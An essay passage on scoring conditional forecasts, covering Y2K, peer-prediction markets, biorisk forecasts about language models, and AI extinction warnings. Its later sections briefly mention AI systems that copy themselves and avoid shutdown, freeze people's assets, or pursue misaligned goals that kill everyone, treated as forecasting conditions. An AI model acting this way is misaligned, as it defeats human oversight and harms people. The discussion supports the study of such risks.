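- **The countries were less vulnerable.** The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, and also Russia and eastern Europe, depended less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts that this may be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that the danger was supposed to lie in old programs on old mainframes, so less advanced countries should have suffered more.
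- **They benefited from other people's repairs.** Quiggin replies that the experts had said each organisation must check huge numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do on another country's behalf. And if it was possible to copy the American solutions cheaply, Australia should have done so too.
- **They had failures and hid them.** Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said that there had been more trouble abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed, as Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* relates. The President's council in Washington said much the same about American small businesses, and noted that over 70% of companies in surveys had already had faults before the new year without the public noticing. Quiggin takes this as support for his own view, since it means that organisations could repair the faults as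 they appeared.
- **They did more than it seemed.** The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which began work in February 1999 under the United Nations, describes a joint effort with officials and companies in over 170 countries.

Quiggin's reply about hidden failures is convincing, because nobody can hide a collapsed banking system. His reply about repairs made elsewhere is weaker. It shows that the experts were wrong to insist on checking every device, but the big software and equipment makers may still have removed much of the danger everywhere, in Italy as well as Australia.

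An excuse for a warning that didn't come true weakens the evidence against the warner much more if it covers all countries together than if it applies to each one separately. Suppose a warner gives each unrepaired country a 50% chance of serious failures, a critic gives it 2%, and ten such countries have none. If the countries really were unrepaired and otherwise like the rest, that outcome is more than 800 times as likely if the critic is right. Now suppose there was a 50% chance that something protected a country, whoever is right. If that chance applies to each country separately, the evidence still favours the critic by about 16 to 1. If a single cause, such as repairs by the software makers, protected either all ten or none, the ratio is only about 1.8 to 1. Adding more countries would not help the critic, because the same excuse covers them all.

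Quiggin's second argument doesn't depend on other countries. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultants Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. Nobody reported a critical system failure that year, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This makes good use of early evidence but is a little too confident. If the true average for 1999 had been three critical failures, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 5%, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000. The calculation also treats failures as independent, although the most alarming predictions were about one failure setting off others.

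The comparison is most useful as evidence of how much repair was necessary. Even Italy had worked on its critical systems, although most advocates of repairs thought the work inadequate. Italy therefore shows fairly well that a modest effort was enough there, and the unrepaired schools and small firms show that organisations like them could wait for a fault and then fix it. Neither shows what would have happened if every bank and power company in the world had done nothing, which is closer to what Koskinen was talking about. Quiggin would have combined vigorous repairs to the most critical systems with "fix on failure" for the rest.

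Better records would have helped. The Australian government's report on a programme that had cost the country an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long and didn't compare costs with benefits. A simple survey comparing schools that had and hadn't made repairs, in the same country and with similar computers, would have removed many of the differences that people argue about when comparing Italy with the United States. Quiggin explains that officials had little reason to want such a survey, because those who recommended repairs could always attribute a quiet new year to their own work, while those who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure.

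This comparison assumes that the places are alike in everything that matters except the condition. For the dam, a scorer would have to find other operators who filled a reservoir with a similar spillway in a similar state, and ask why they did so, because they may have known that their dams were stronger. Such comparisons can include real catastrophes, which correcting for inputs and selecting near cases cannot do if nothing close to the condition has ever happened. But they require that someone has met the condition. If nobody has, a scorer can only look at smaller, related cases, and the result depends almost entirely on how similar those cases are to the one in the warning. If the catastrophe would reach every country at once, no country would be left unaffected for comparison.

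## Scoring forecasts by other forecasters' answers

If nobody anywhere has met the condition, a scorer can't compare a forecast with an outcome but can still compare it with other people's forecasts. An organiser could ask several people the question about the dam and pay each according to the others' answers. Researchers call such methods *peer prediction*.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such methods. They suit questions about the effects of a policy that nobody adopted, or about events the forecasters won't live to see. They also suit forecasts of global catastrophe, because forecasters who can collect a reward only if the catastrophe doesn't happen do best by calling it impossible. If the outcome will be known in time, Lehmann prefers to score forecasts against it, because people who are paid for matching one another can collude.

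The simplest method pays two people if their answers match, but it discourages them from using anything unusual they know. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. Similarly, an engineer who alone knows about a cavity under the spillway has an incentive to ignore it and guess what everyone else will say.

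### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, try to reduce this problem by choosing carefully whom people have to match:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each team discusses the question, and each member submits a forecast.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
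4. Each member earns a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their own forecast and the other team's median.

Forecasters can also be asked directly about the effect of an action. They would suppose that the operators fill the reservoir tomorrow without repairs and that everything else stays the same. They then don't have to consider what kind of operators would do this, so their answers are estimates of P(C|do(X)).

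Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could all win without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the work, and expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer, they should do it too.

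In a more general model, a forecaster who announces f has the utility

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts and C(e) is the cost of effort. The weight α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's own estimate and the average they expect from the others. If everyone's evidence is unbiased, and nobody knows anything about anyone else's, these two numbers are the same and honesty pays.

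But if the engineer believes 40% and expects the other team to say 10%, their best answer is 10% when they care only about the prize and 25% when they care equally about the truth. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias from one another. They also recommend large teams, so that someone on the other side probably knows whatever you know. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a particular fact, a team of 50 misses it 0.5% of the time, but a team of 12, the size used in one of their studies, misses it 28% of the time.

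To prevent collusion, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

### What the experiments found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, Covid cases and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 bonuses based on how close their forecasts were to the real results. Another competed for the same bonuses based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In the control group, the bonuses went to people drawn at random.

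The table shows the median forecaster's error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. More negative numbers are better. (The control group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average error.)

| Group | People | Error on the middle estimate | Error over the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
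| Scored against results | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimate, the two scored groups did about equally well, and both did clearly better than the control group. Over the whole range, the group scored against the panel did somewhat worse than the group scored against results (p = 0.03), but still better than the control group. The scored groups spent roughly 41 to 44 minutes on the survey, and the control group spent 37.

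This is good evidence that people work harder and forecast better when they have to predict a panel they respect. But as Lehmann points out, it isn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the panel was separate and nobody on it had to predict the participants. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize for accuracy against real results, so the arrangement still depended on outcomes. If the operators repair the spillway, an organiser can't pay the panel for accuracy.

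The second study was closer to the problem of an unmet condition. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' middle estimates put the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was lower for the 25th percentile (0.60) and the 75th (0.74), which matters because warnings usually concern the extremes.

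Agreement between the teams doesn't show that either was right, because both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. They expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020 if policy didn't change, and there were almost 379,000. The error was more than twice the largest effect they predicted for any policy, a saving of over 40,000 lives. As with the forecasts for the 2020 election, the estimated differences between policies could still be right.

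Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking of policies with later research. The forecasters' view that banning only large gatherings did little matched that research. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasters had a stricter order in mind than most American states adopted. That may be correct, but warners also give this kind of explanation when they claim that a condition was "not really" met.

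In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%.

Lehmann considers the evidence for peer prediction in general "sparse and weak", and mostly blames the complexity of the methods. People who don't understand how their answers affect their pay can't respond to the incentive. But he reports an encouraging newer experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events. Forecasters whose scores depended on a combination of other people's forecasts were more accurate than those with no incentive, and about as accurate as those with ordinary Brier scores.

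### Markets that settle themselves

In a reciprocal tournament, the teams don't learn from each other until the end. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and announce their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee, and the organiser pays everyone else according to the last trader's forecast. If a trader moves the probability from p to q and the last trader says z, the payment is

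b × [z ln(q/p) + (1 − z) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))],

where b again sets the size of the stakes. Srinivasan and colleagues call this a *cross-entropy* rule. The cross-entropy of q relative to z is the average logarithmic penalty for announcing q if the true probability is z, and the payment is the amount by which the trader has reduced it.

Suppose the critic has put the dam's risk at 5%, the engineer raises it to 40%, and b is €100. An ordinary market with the logarithmic rule would pay the engineer €208 if the dam failed and charge €46 if it held. The self-resolving market pays the average of these two amounts, weighted by the last trader's forecast. If the last trader says 30%, the engineer receives 0.3 × 208 − 0.7 × 46, or about €30. If the last trader says 40%, the engineer receives €56, and if the last trader goes back to 5%, the engineer loses €33. The engineer breaks even if the last trader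 says about 18%, which is also the break-even probability under the ordinary logarithmic rule.

Using the next trader as the judge wouldn't work, because the engineer could mislead that person. In one of the paper's examples, the market stands at 50%, and the first trader's private information should move it to either 49% or 99%. The second trader knows almost nothing. If the first trader's true estimate is 49%, announcing it earns practically nothing. If the first trader falsely announces 99%, the second trader believes it and repeats it, and with b at €100 the first trader makes about €64.

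The remedy is to put enough traders between the liar and the judge for their evidence to outweigh the lie. If each trader's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that, with 21 later traders, the engineer should expect the last forecast to be within one percentage point of what the engineer believes, whatever the engineer announces. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 traders, which is more people than have independent evidence about most damaged spillways.

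The organiser gives those last 21 traders the flat fee because no suitable trader is left to judge them. To also have about 20 traders whose pay depends on their forecasts, the organiser would set a 1 in 41 chance that the market closes after each forecast. Nobody knows who will be last, so a trader can't wait for that position to manipulate everyone else's payments. If all traders repeat the posted number, they earn nothing, which makes copying less attractive than in a simple matching game.

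Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Their proof relies on several assumptions:

- Before seeing any evidence, all the traders would have given the same probabilities to every combination of evidence and outcome, and they all know this.
- Every trader has some evidence of their own, and nobody's evidence is overwhelming.
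- The traders' pieces of evidence are independent once the answer is given, so that if you knew the dam would fail, one trader's evidence would tell you nothing more about another's.
- The traders use probability flawlessly, care only about their average winnings, and trade once each.

The third assumption fails if everyone relies on the same inspection report, because 21 traders who repeat its mistake add no new information. The fourth excludes a construction firm that profits from early filling, as well as friends who agree to support each other's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't tested the market on real traders and call such tests the most important next step.

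*Evidence Markets* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, tries a different way to settle a market without an outside ruling. Traders submit evidence, and the market uses it to score each possible answer, then draws the final answer at random with odds that depend on the scores. A trader then has to forecast the final answer rather than the event, and can influence that answer by choosing which evidence to submit.

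### When the two sides start from different beliefs

The first assumption is that forecasters share a prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs before seeing any evidence. If so, people who disagree must have seen different evidence, and would agree once they knew each other's conclusions. Many disputes about warnings don't fit this assumption. If the engineer and the critic have read the same reports, understand each other's arguments and still give probabilities of 40% and 5%, they don't share a prior.

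Brown and McCormick (2026) consider this case in *Carroll Mechanisms*, while looking for ways to help groups argue and decide. They imagine two populations of traders, each with its own prior, and argue that the two can't ignore each other in equilibrium. Suppose each population dismissed the other's forecasts as noise and pushed the price back towards its own view. If the last trader came from the first population, the organiser would pay everyone in the second according to beliefs they reject, so they would do better by anticipating this. Brown and McCormick conclude that the market is probably not truthful in general when priors differ, and that the result might resemble a vote by token holders. Their argument is informal, and they leave open how far apart the priors have to be before traders stop forecasting honestly.

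For example, suppose half of the traders in the dam market believe 40%, half believe 5%, and neither side can persuade the other. A trader who thinks the last forecast is equally likely to come from either side should announce the average, 22.5%. If the market stands at 5%, an engineer who does this expects to make about €18, compared with €11 for honestly announcing 40%. If everyone reasons this way, the price could settle at 22.5%, which nobody believes. If four traders in five were critics, the same reasoning would give 12%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the concrete.

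Reciprocal scoring also lets whoever chooses the panel influence the answer, much as whoever appoints a panel to rule on the repairs can, and using the median can make this problem worse. If seven critics and six warners all answer honestly, the median is 5%, but replacing one critic with a warner raises it to 40%.

It may be better to treat the two sides as separate groups and score how well each understands the other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe a proposal by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. In the same way, the engineer could forecast the critics' median, and the critic could forecast the warners' median. An engineer who expects the critics to say 30% when they say 5% has misunderstood them, which is worth knowing even if the engineer is right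 about the dam.

### Checking the panel

A panel can also agree on a wrong answer. If both teams take the strength of old concrete from the same mistaken handbook, they may both arrive at 6% and earn the full prize. If the operators then repair the spillway, no later event will reveal the mistake. The organiser gets a considered estimate from people who had a reason to think hard, which is more useful than a casual opinion but adds no evidence about the dam beyond what the panel already knew.

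Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept much of this. They call such scores a "silver standard" and advise people to trust them only as far as they reduce noise and bias or help to predict things that can be checked. They also recommend asking forecasters to predict both a distant event and what the other team will say about it, with the two questions asked together. The second answer can be scored within days.

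In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 and predicted one another's estimates. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the top fifth of superforecasters at predicting others put the risk at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, and treats this as a reason to take their lower estimates seriously.

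The pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, those participants would predict the others well without understanding anyone's arguments, and those who gave high estimates would predict badly. This would happen whether the risk was high or low, so the pattern is weak evidence against a warner whose view is in the minority.

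Comparing the same people's forecasts with real events would be a better check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that questions resolving by 2030 should help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-term risks.

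An organiser could run the same check on dams by asking the panel about a hundred damaged spillways and waiting to see which reservoirs the operators fill without repairs. If they filled about 20, the organiser could find out whether the forecasters who best predicted the other team's answers also best predicted the failures. But the operators would probably have filled the reservoirs that looked safest, so a panel that did well on those 20 might still be wrong about the other 80.

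## When the condition is met but the catastrophe is too rare to score

Sometimes everyone agrees that a warning's condition was met, but we still can't tell from what happened who was right, because the catastrophe would be rare even if the warner's estimate were correct. Observing twenty similar dams would usually be enough to choose between the engineer's 40% and the critic's 5%. But warnings about global catastrophes often concern risks of around 1% a year, and we have only one world to observe.

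### Forecasts about AI and epidemics

Between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, might affect the risk of epidemics. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

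The panel also gave forecasts under 13 conditions, each a capability AI might gain. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. Under that condition, the experts' median forecast of the yearly risk was 1.5%, five times their median without it. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

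This condition is much less open to dispute than "adequately repaired" because it is measured by a test. Tests published in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists, which most of the panel had expected to happen after 2030. The panel was badly wrong about when the condition would be met, but how dangerous the world becomes once it is met is a separate question.

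The condition may already have been met while the panel was answering. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, publicly available models had overtaken expert virologists many months before anyone could confirm it. If the models had also caught up with the best team by that winter, the panel forecast 0.3% without knowing that its condition was already met.

Anyone who gives both median figures must think the condition unlikely. The ordinary risk is an average over the cases where the condition holds and the cases where it doesn't:

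P(C) = P(X) × P(C|X) + P(not X) × P(C|not X).

If P(C) is 0.3% and P(C|X) is 1.5%, then P(X) can't exceed 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no panel member holds both. A forecaster who does hold both and then learns that the condition was met has to revise one of them.

The chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* uses a test result in the first quarter of 2026 as the condition and an epidemic in 2028 as the outcome. If models pass the test earlier, people have longer to misuse them, but companies and governments also have longer to guard against misuse, so it isn't obvious which way a scorer should adjust the 1.5%.

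### How little a quiet year reveals

Suppose a critic agrees that the condition was met but thinks AI makes no difference, so that the risk is still 0.3%. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% on the critic's view and 98.5% on the panel's. The ratio is

0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012,

so a quiet year favours the critic by about 1.2%. To build up evidence of ten to one, the world would need

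ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 190

quiet years in a row. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for all that time, although AI systems change every few months.

The Brier score has the same problem. If 2028 is quiet, the critic scores 0.000009 and the panel 0.000225, a lead of about 0.0002. The critic in the dam example led by 0.1575 when the dam held. A forecaster who always announces 0% beats both the critic and the panel in every quiet year.

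An epidemic would be stronger evidence, but it would favour the panel by only five to one, and at a yearly risk of 1.5% the average wait for the first one would be 67 years. Someone would also have to rule that people had caused it, and scientists still disagree about whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident.

Counting smaller outbreaks would produce evidence faster. If they were ten times as common, and AI multiplied their risk by five as well, the yearly risk would be 3% without AI's effect and 15% with it, and about 17 years without an outbreak would favor the 3% figure by ten to one. But a critic could reasonably deny that AI raises the risk of small outbreaks that much, because most of those that people cause might be accidents in professional laboratories, where help from a chatbot matters less.

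### Whether forecasters move as they said they would

A scorer can question the panel again without waiting for an epidemic. A forecaster who says "0.3% now, but 1.5% if AI matches the virologists" has said in advance how much that news would change their estimate. If the news arrives and they learn nothing else that bears on the risk, they must move to 1.5% under Bayes' theorem. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute planned to question the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as predicted, and that this would take months.

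This check can't show whether 1.5% is correct, since a panel could move to 1.5% when the true risk was 0.1%. But the check can reveal conditional forecasts that people drop when they become inconvenient. A government might decide not to act until AI reaches some level because experts have said they would worry only then. If the experts still don't worry when AI gets there, the government has relied on a promise they didn't keep. This is a real possibility, because Tetlock's hedgehogs made only about a fifth of the prescribed change when events went against them. The check applies equally to sceptics who say what would alarm them and to worried experts who say what would reassure them.

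The scorer has to choose how to measure a partial move. A forecaster who promised to go from 0.3% to 1.5% but went only to 0.9% has covered half the distance in percentage points. Measured by ratios, the forecaster has covered 68% of it (ln 3 / ln 5), having tripled the estimate instead of multiplying it by five. Ratios seem the better choice for rare events, since evidence multiplies the odds, and for small risks the odds nearly equal the probability.

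A forecaster's later estimate can also differ from their conditional forecast for a good reason, because they usually learn more than whether the condition was met. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies stopped users from getting round their safeguards and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. An expert who gave both forecasts, saw all of this happen and then announced 0.4% would have updated as they said they would, but a scorer who looked only at the first condition would accuse them of ignoring it.

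For another example, suppose a forecaster thinks that when AI passes the virology test, there is an even chance that it can give real help in a laboratory, with a yearly risk of 2.7%, or that it is only good at exam questions, with a risk of 0.3%. The average is 1.5%. Then a careful trial finds that AI gives beginners little help, a result four times as likely if AI is only good at exams. The chance of real help falls from 50% to 20%, and the forecast becomes

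0.2 × 2.7% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.78%.

This forecaster has reasoned correctly and still stopped well short of 1.5%.

Forecasters who would rather not change their forecasts can also say "I have learned something else since." A scorer can make this excuse harder to abuse by asking them beforehand what other news would change their forecasts, and by how much. It also helps to question them again soon after the condition is met, before much else has happened.

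### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

The institute has tried something similar with a different panel. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners complete a set of laboratory tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who predicted those results before they knew them.

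| Share of beginners who completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The panel clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded, and only four did. But the trial is a much weaker test of how much AI *multiplies* a beginner's chances. The panel's two medians imply a factor of 2.25. Hong and colleagues measured 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the panel's figure. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated a factor of about 1.4, with a similar upper limit. The trial therefore shows that any help beginners got from the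 models of mid-2025 was probably modest, but not that AI was useless to them. Newer models may help more.

The panel had also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and 65 of the 77 members estimated it again three months later, once they knew the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median went from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates of what beginners could achieve fell much more, which makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who already have the skills.

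Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate the risk if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the beginners with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did while the group without AI stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half succeeded. On this scale, going from the expected 27% to the actual 5% would cut the estimate by more than half, whereas the panel's median fell by a third. The comparison is rough because the scale is for a later trial with better models, but the panel did move in the direction that its conditional forecasts implied.

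Some of the change in the forecasts may have had nothing to do with the trial. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts before they answered again, and the range of their answers narrowed considerably. A forecaster who lowered an estimate might have been reacting to the beginners' failures, to the other forecasters or to both. The organisers could have separated these effects by telling a random half of the panel only the trial results.

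The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results put the risk of an epidemic at a median of 0.18% before seeing them and 0.10% after, slightly below the rest of the panel. The middle half of the whole panel's estimates initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%, so skill at predicting the trial explains very little of the disagreement about epidemics.

The two studies can't be combined into a single test, because they used different panels and worded the outcome differently. In the first, experts said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI did so by April 2025, yet the second panel, surveyed after that, began at 0.3%. The second study counted an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people *or* did $1 trillion of damage, and that broader wording should if anything have raised the estimate. But the second panel might never have accepted the 1.5%, so its lower estimate doesn't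 show that the first panel would have abandoned its forecast. And if the original experts were to answer after reading about the trial, a figure well below 1.5% could be reasonable.

### Choosing conditions that will be settled soon

If the outcome will never provide a useful score, it helps to pick conditions that will be settled in a few years and would change people's minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find such conditions for the claim that AI will cause human extinction (defined as a fall in the population below 5,000) by 2100. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters what events would substantially shift their estimates, then turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them.

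They then ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster should expect the answer to change their mind. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low, and so does one about a likely event that would barely change anyone's view.

An earlier report on a related project illustrates the measure with someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. If the event happens, their estimate of the risk will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these figures must average 25%, because nobody can expect in advance to move in a particular direction. Under the logarithmic rule, learning whether the event happens would lower this person's expected penalty from 0.562 to 0.533, which is about 5% of the reduction they would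 get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For a sceptic who starts at 1% and would go to 3.37% or 0.41%, the share is about 10%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The best of them reached 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

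That is a large difference, but it comes from only eight forecasters, who often had to answer very quickly and were already sceptical about AI risk. The platform questions also had a different purpose, since people usually write them because the event itself is interesting. The most informative question, whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, runs until 2050. The events that would most change a sceptic's mind tend to occur close to the catastrophe, when a warning may come too late to be useful.

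A high value of information is also only a forecaster's prediction of how much their own views would change. The researchers suggest following up from 2030, as the questions begin to resolve, to see whether people's views change as much as they expected.

### A debate between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the same institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports how much eight weeks of reading, messages and video calls changed their views. The outcome was an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, so in some cases a forecast could not be scored for a very long time.

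| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides barely converged, and part of the change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

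The fourth row of the table shows that the two sides hardly disagreed about the condition. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing the risk by the chance of powerful AI gives a conditional probability of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried experts. (This is only an approximation because the figures are medians.) Like the dam's engineer and critic, who agree about the reservoir but disagree about the concrete, the two groups disagree mainly about what follows once the condition is met. But the sceptics don't think the world is safe. They put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, against 40% for the worried group, so much of the dispute is about how quickly the harm would come.

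The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If there were no such finding by 2030, the worried group would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Learning the answer would narrow the typical pair's expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

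That is less disappointing than it sounds. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary, people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would bring them together on average, or they would already disagree less. The average also hides possible large changes. The person in the earlier example expects no change on average, but has a one in five chance of going from 25% to 6.2%.

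For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own members would change their minds over time. This is sensible if you think your colleagues would change their minds only for a good reason. But the test has a weakness, because a group whose members all wait for one another may not react to anything.

Forecasters also need to say whether an event would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. One interview question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that project, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if something like this happened as if it didn't. A reader objected that such an incident might frighten governments into acting, reducing the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered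 each question, and that they might not have expected this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. It added that the worried group in the debate, which overlapped substantially with these experts, had given a lower risk of catastrophe if AI killed many people or did great damage in a series of escalating incidents. Largely the same people therefore expected one kind of incident to raise their estimate and another to lower it. Unless forecasters record these expectations beforehand, a worried expert could cite such an incident as proof of danger, and a sceptic could cite the response to it as proof of safety.

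## AI warnings whose condition is disputed

The best-known warning about AI has a less definite condition than the epidemic forecasts, whose condition was a test result that anyone could look up. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The title is a conditional warning with no probability attached, and the book's argument narrows the condition in two further ways.

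### Three parts of one condition

The warning applies only if someone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's and their alignment work fails the first time it matters.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis before attacking it. Today's main method of training AI is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output scores well. In the paper's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives an AI goals that its developers didn't choose and can't foresee, much as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream. They argue that once the AI is more powerful than humans, it kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work.

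A resolver would struggle with the words "methods like today's". Barnett and colleagues also quote a passage from the book saying that an AI's preferences are very unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained". If a company built a superintelligence with a new method and all went well, Yudkowsky and Soares could say they had warned only about gradient descent, while a critic could point to that passage.

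Failed alignment is a stranger thing to put in the condition, because it is what the two sides mostly disagree about. Let S mean that somebody builds a superintelligence with today's methods, M that its goals don't match ours, and C that everyone dies. Leaving aside any disaster that a well-aligned AI might cause,

P(C|S) = P(M|S) × P(C|S and M).

If a warner puts the chance that alignment fails at 95% and the chance that failed alignment leads to disaster at 95%, while a critic puts them at 10% and 50%, the warner's overall risk is about 90% and the critic's is 5%. If the warning's condition already includes failed alignment, only the second chance is left, and the estimates become 95% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 85 percentage points to 45 because neither side has to forecast whether alignment will fail. "Scaling without adequate alignment leads to disaster" has this defect. The title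 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is better in this respect because it leaves the failure of alignment in the prediction.

### Before and after

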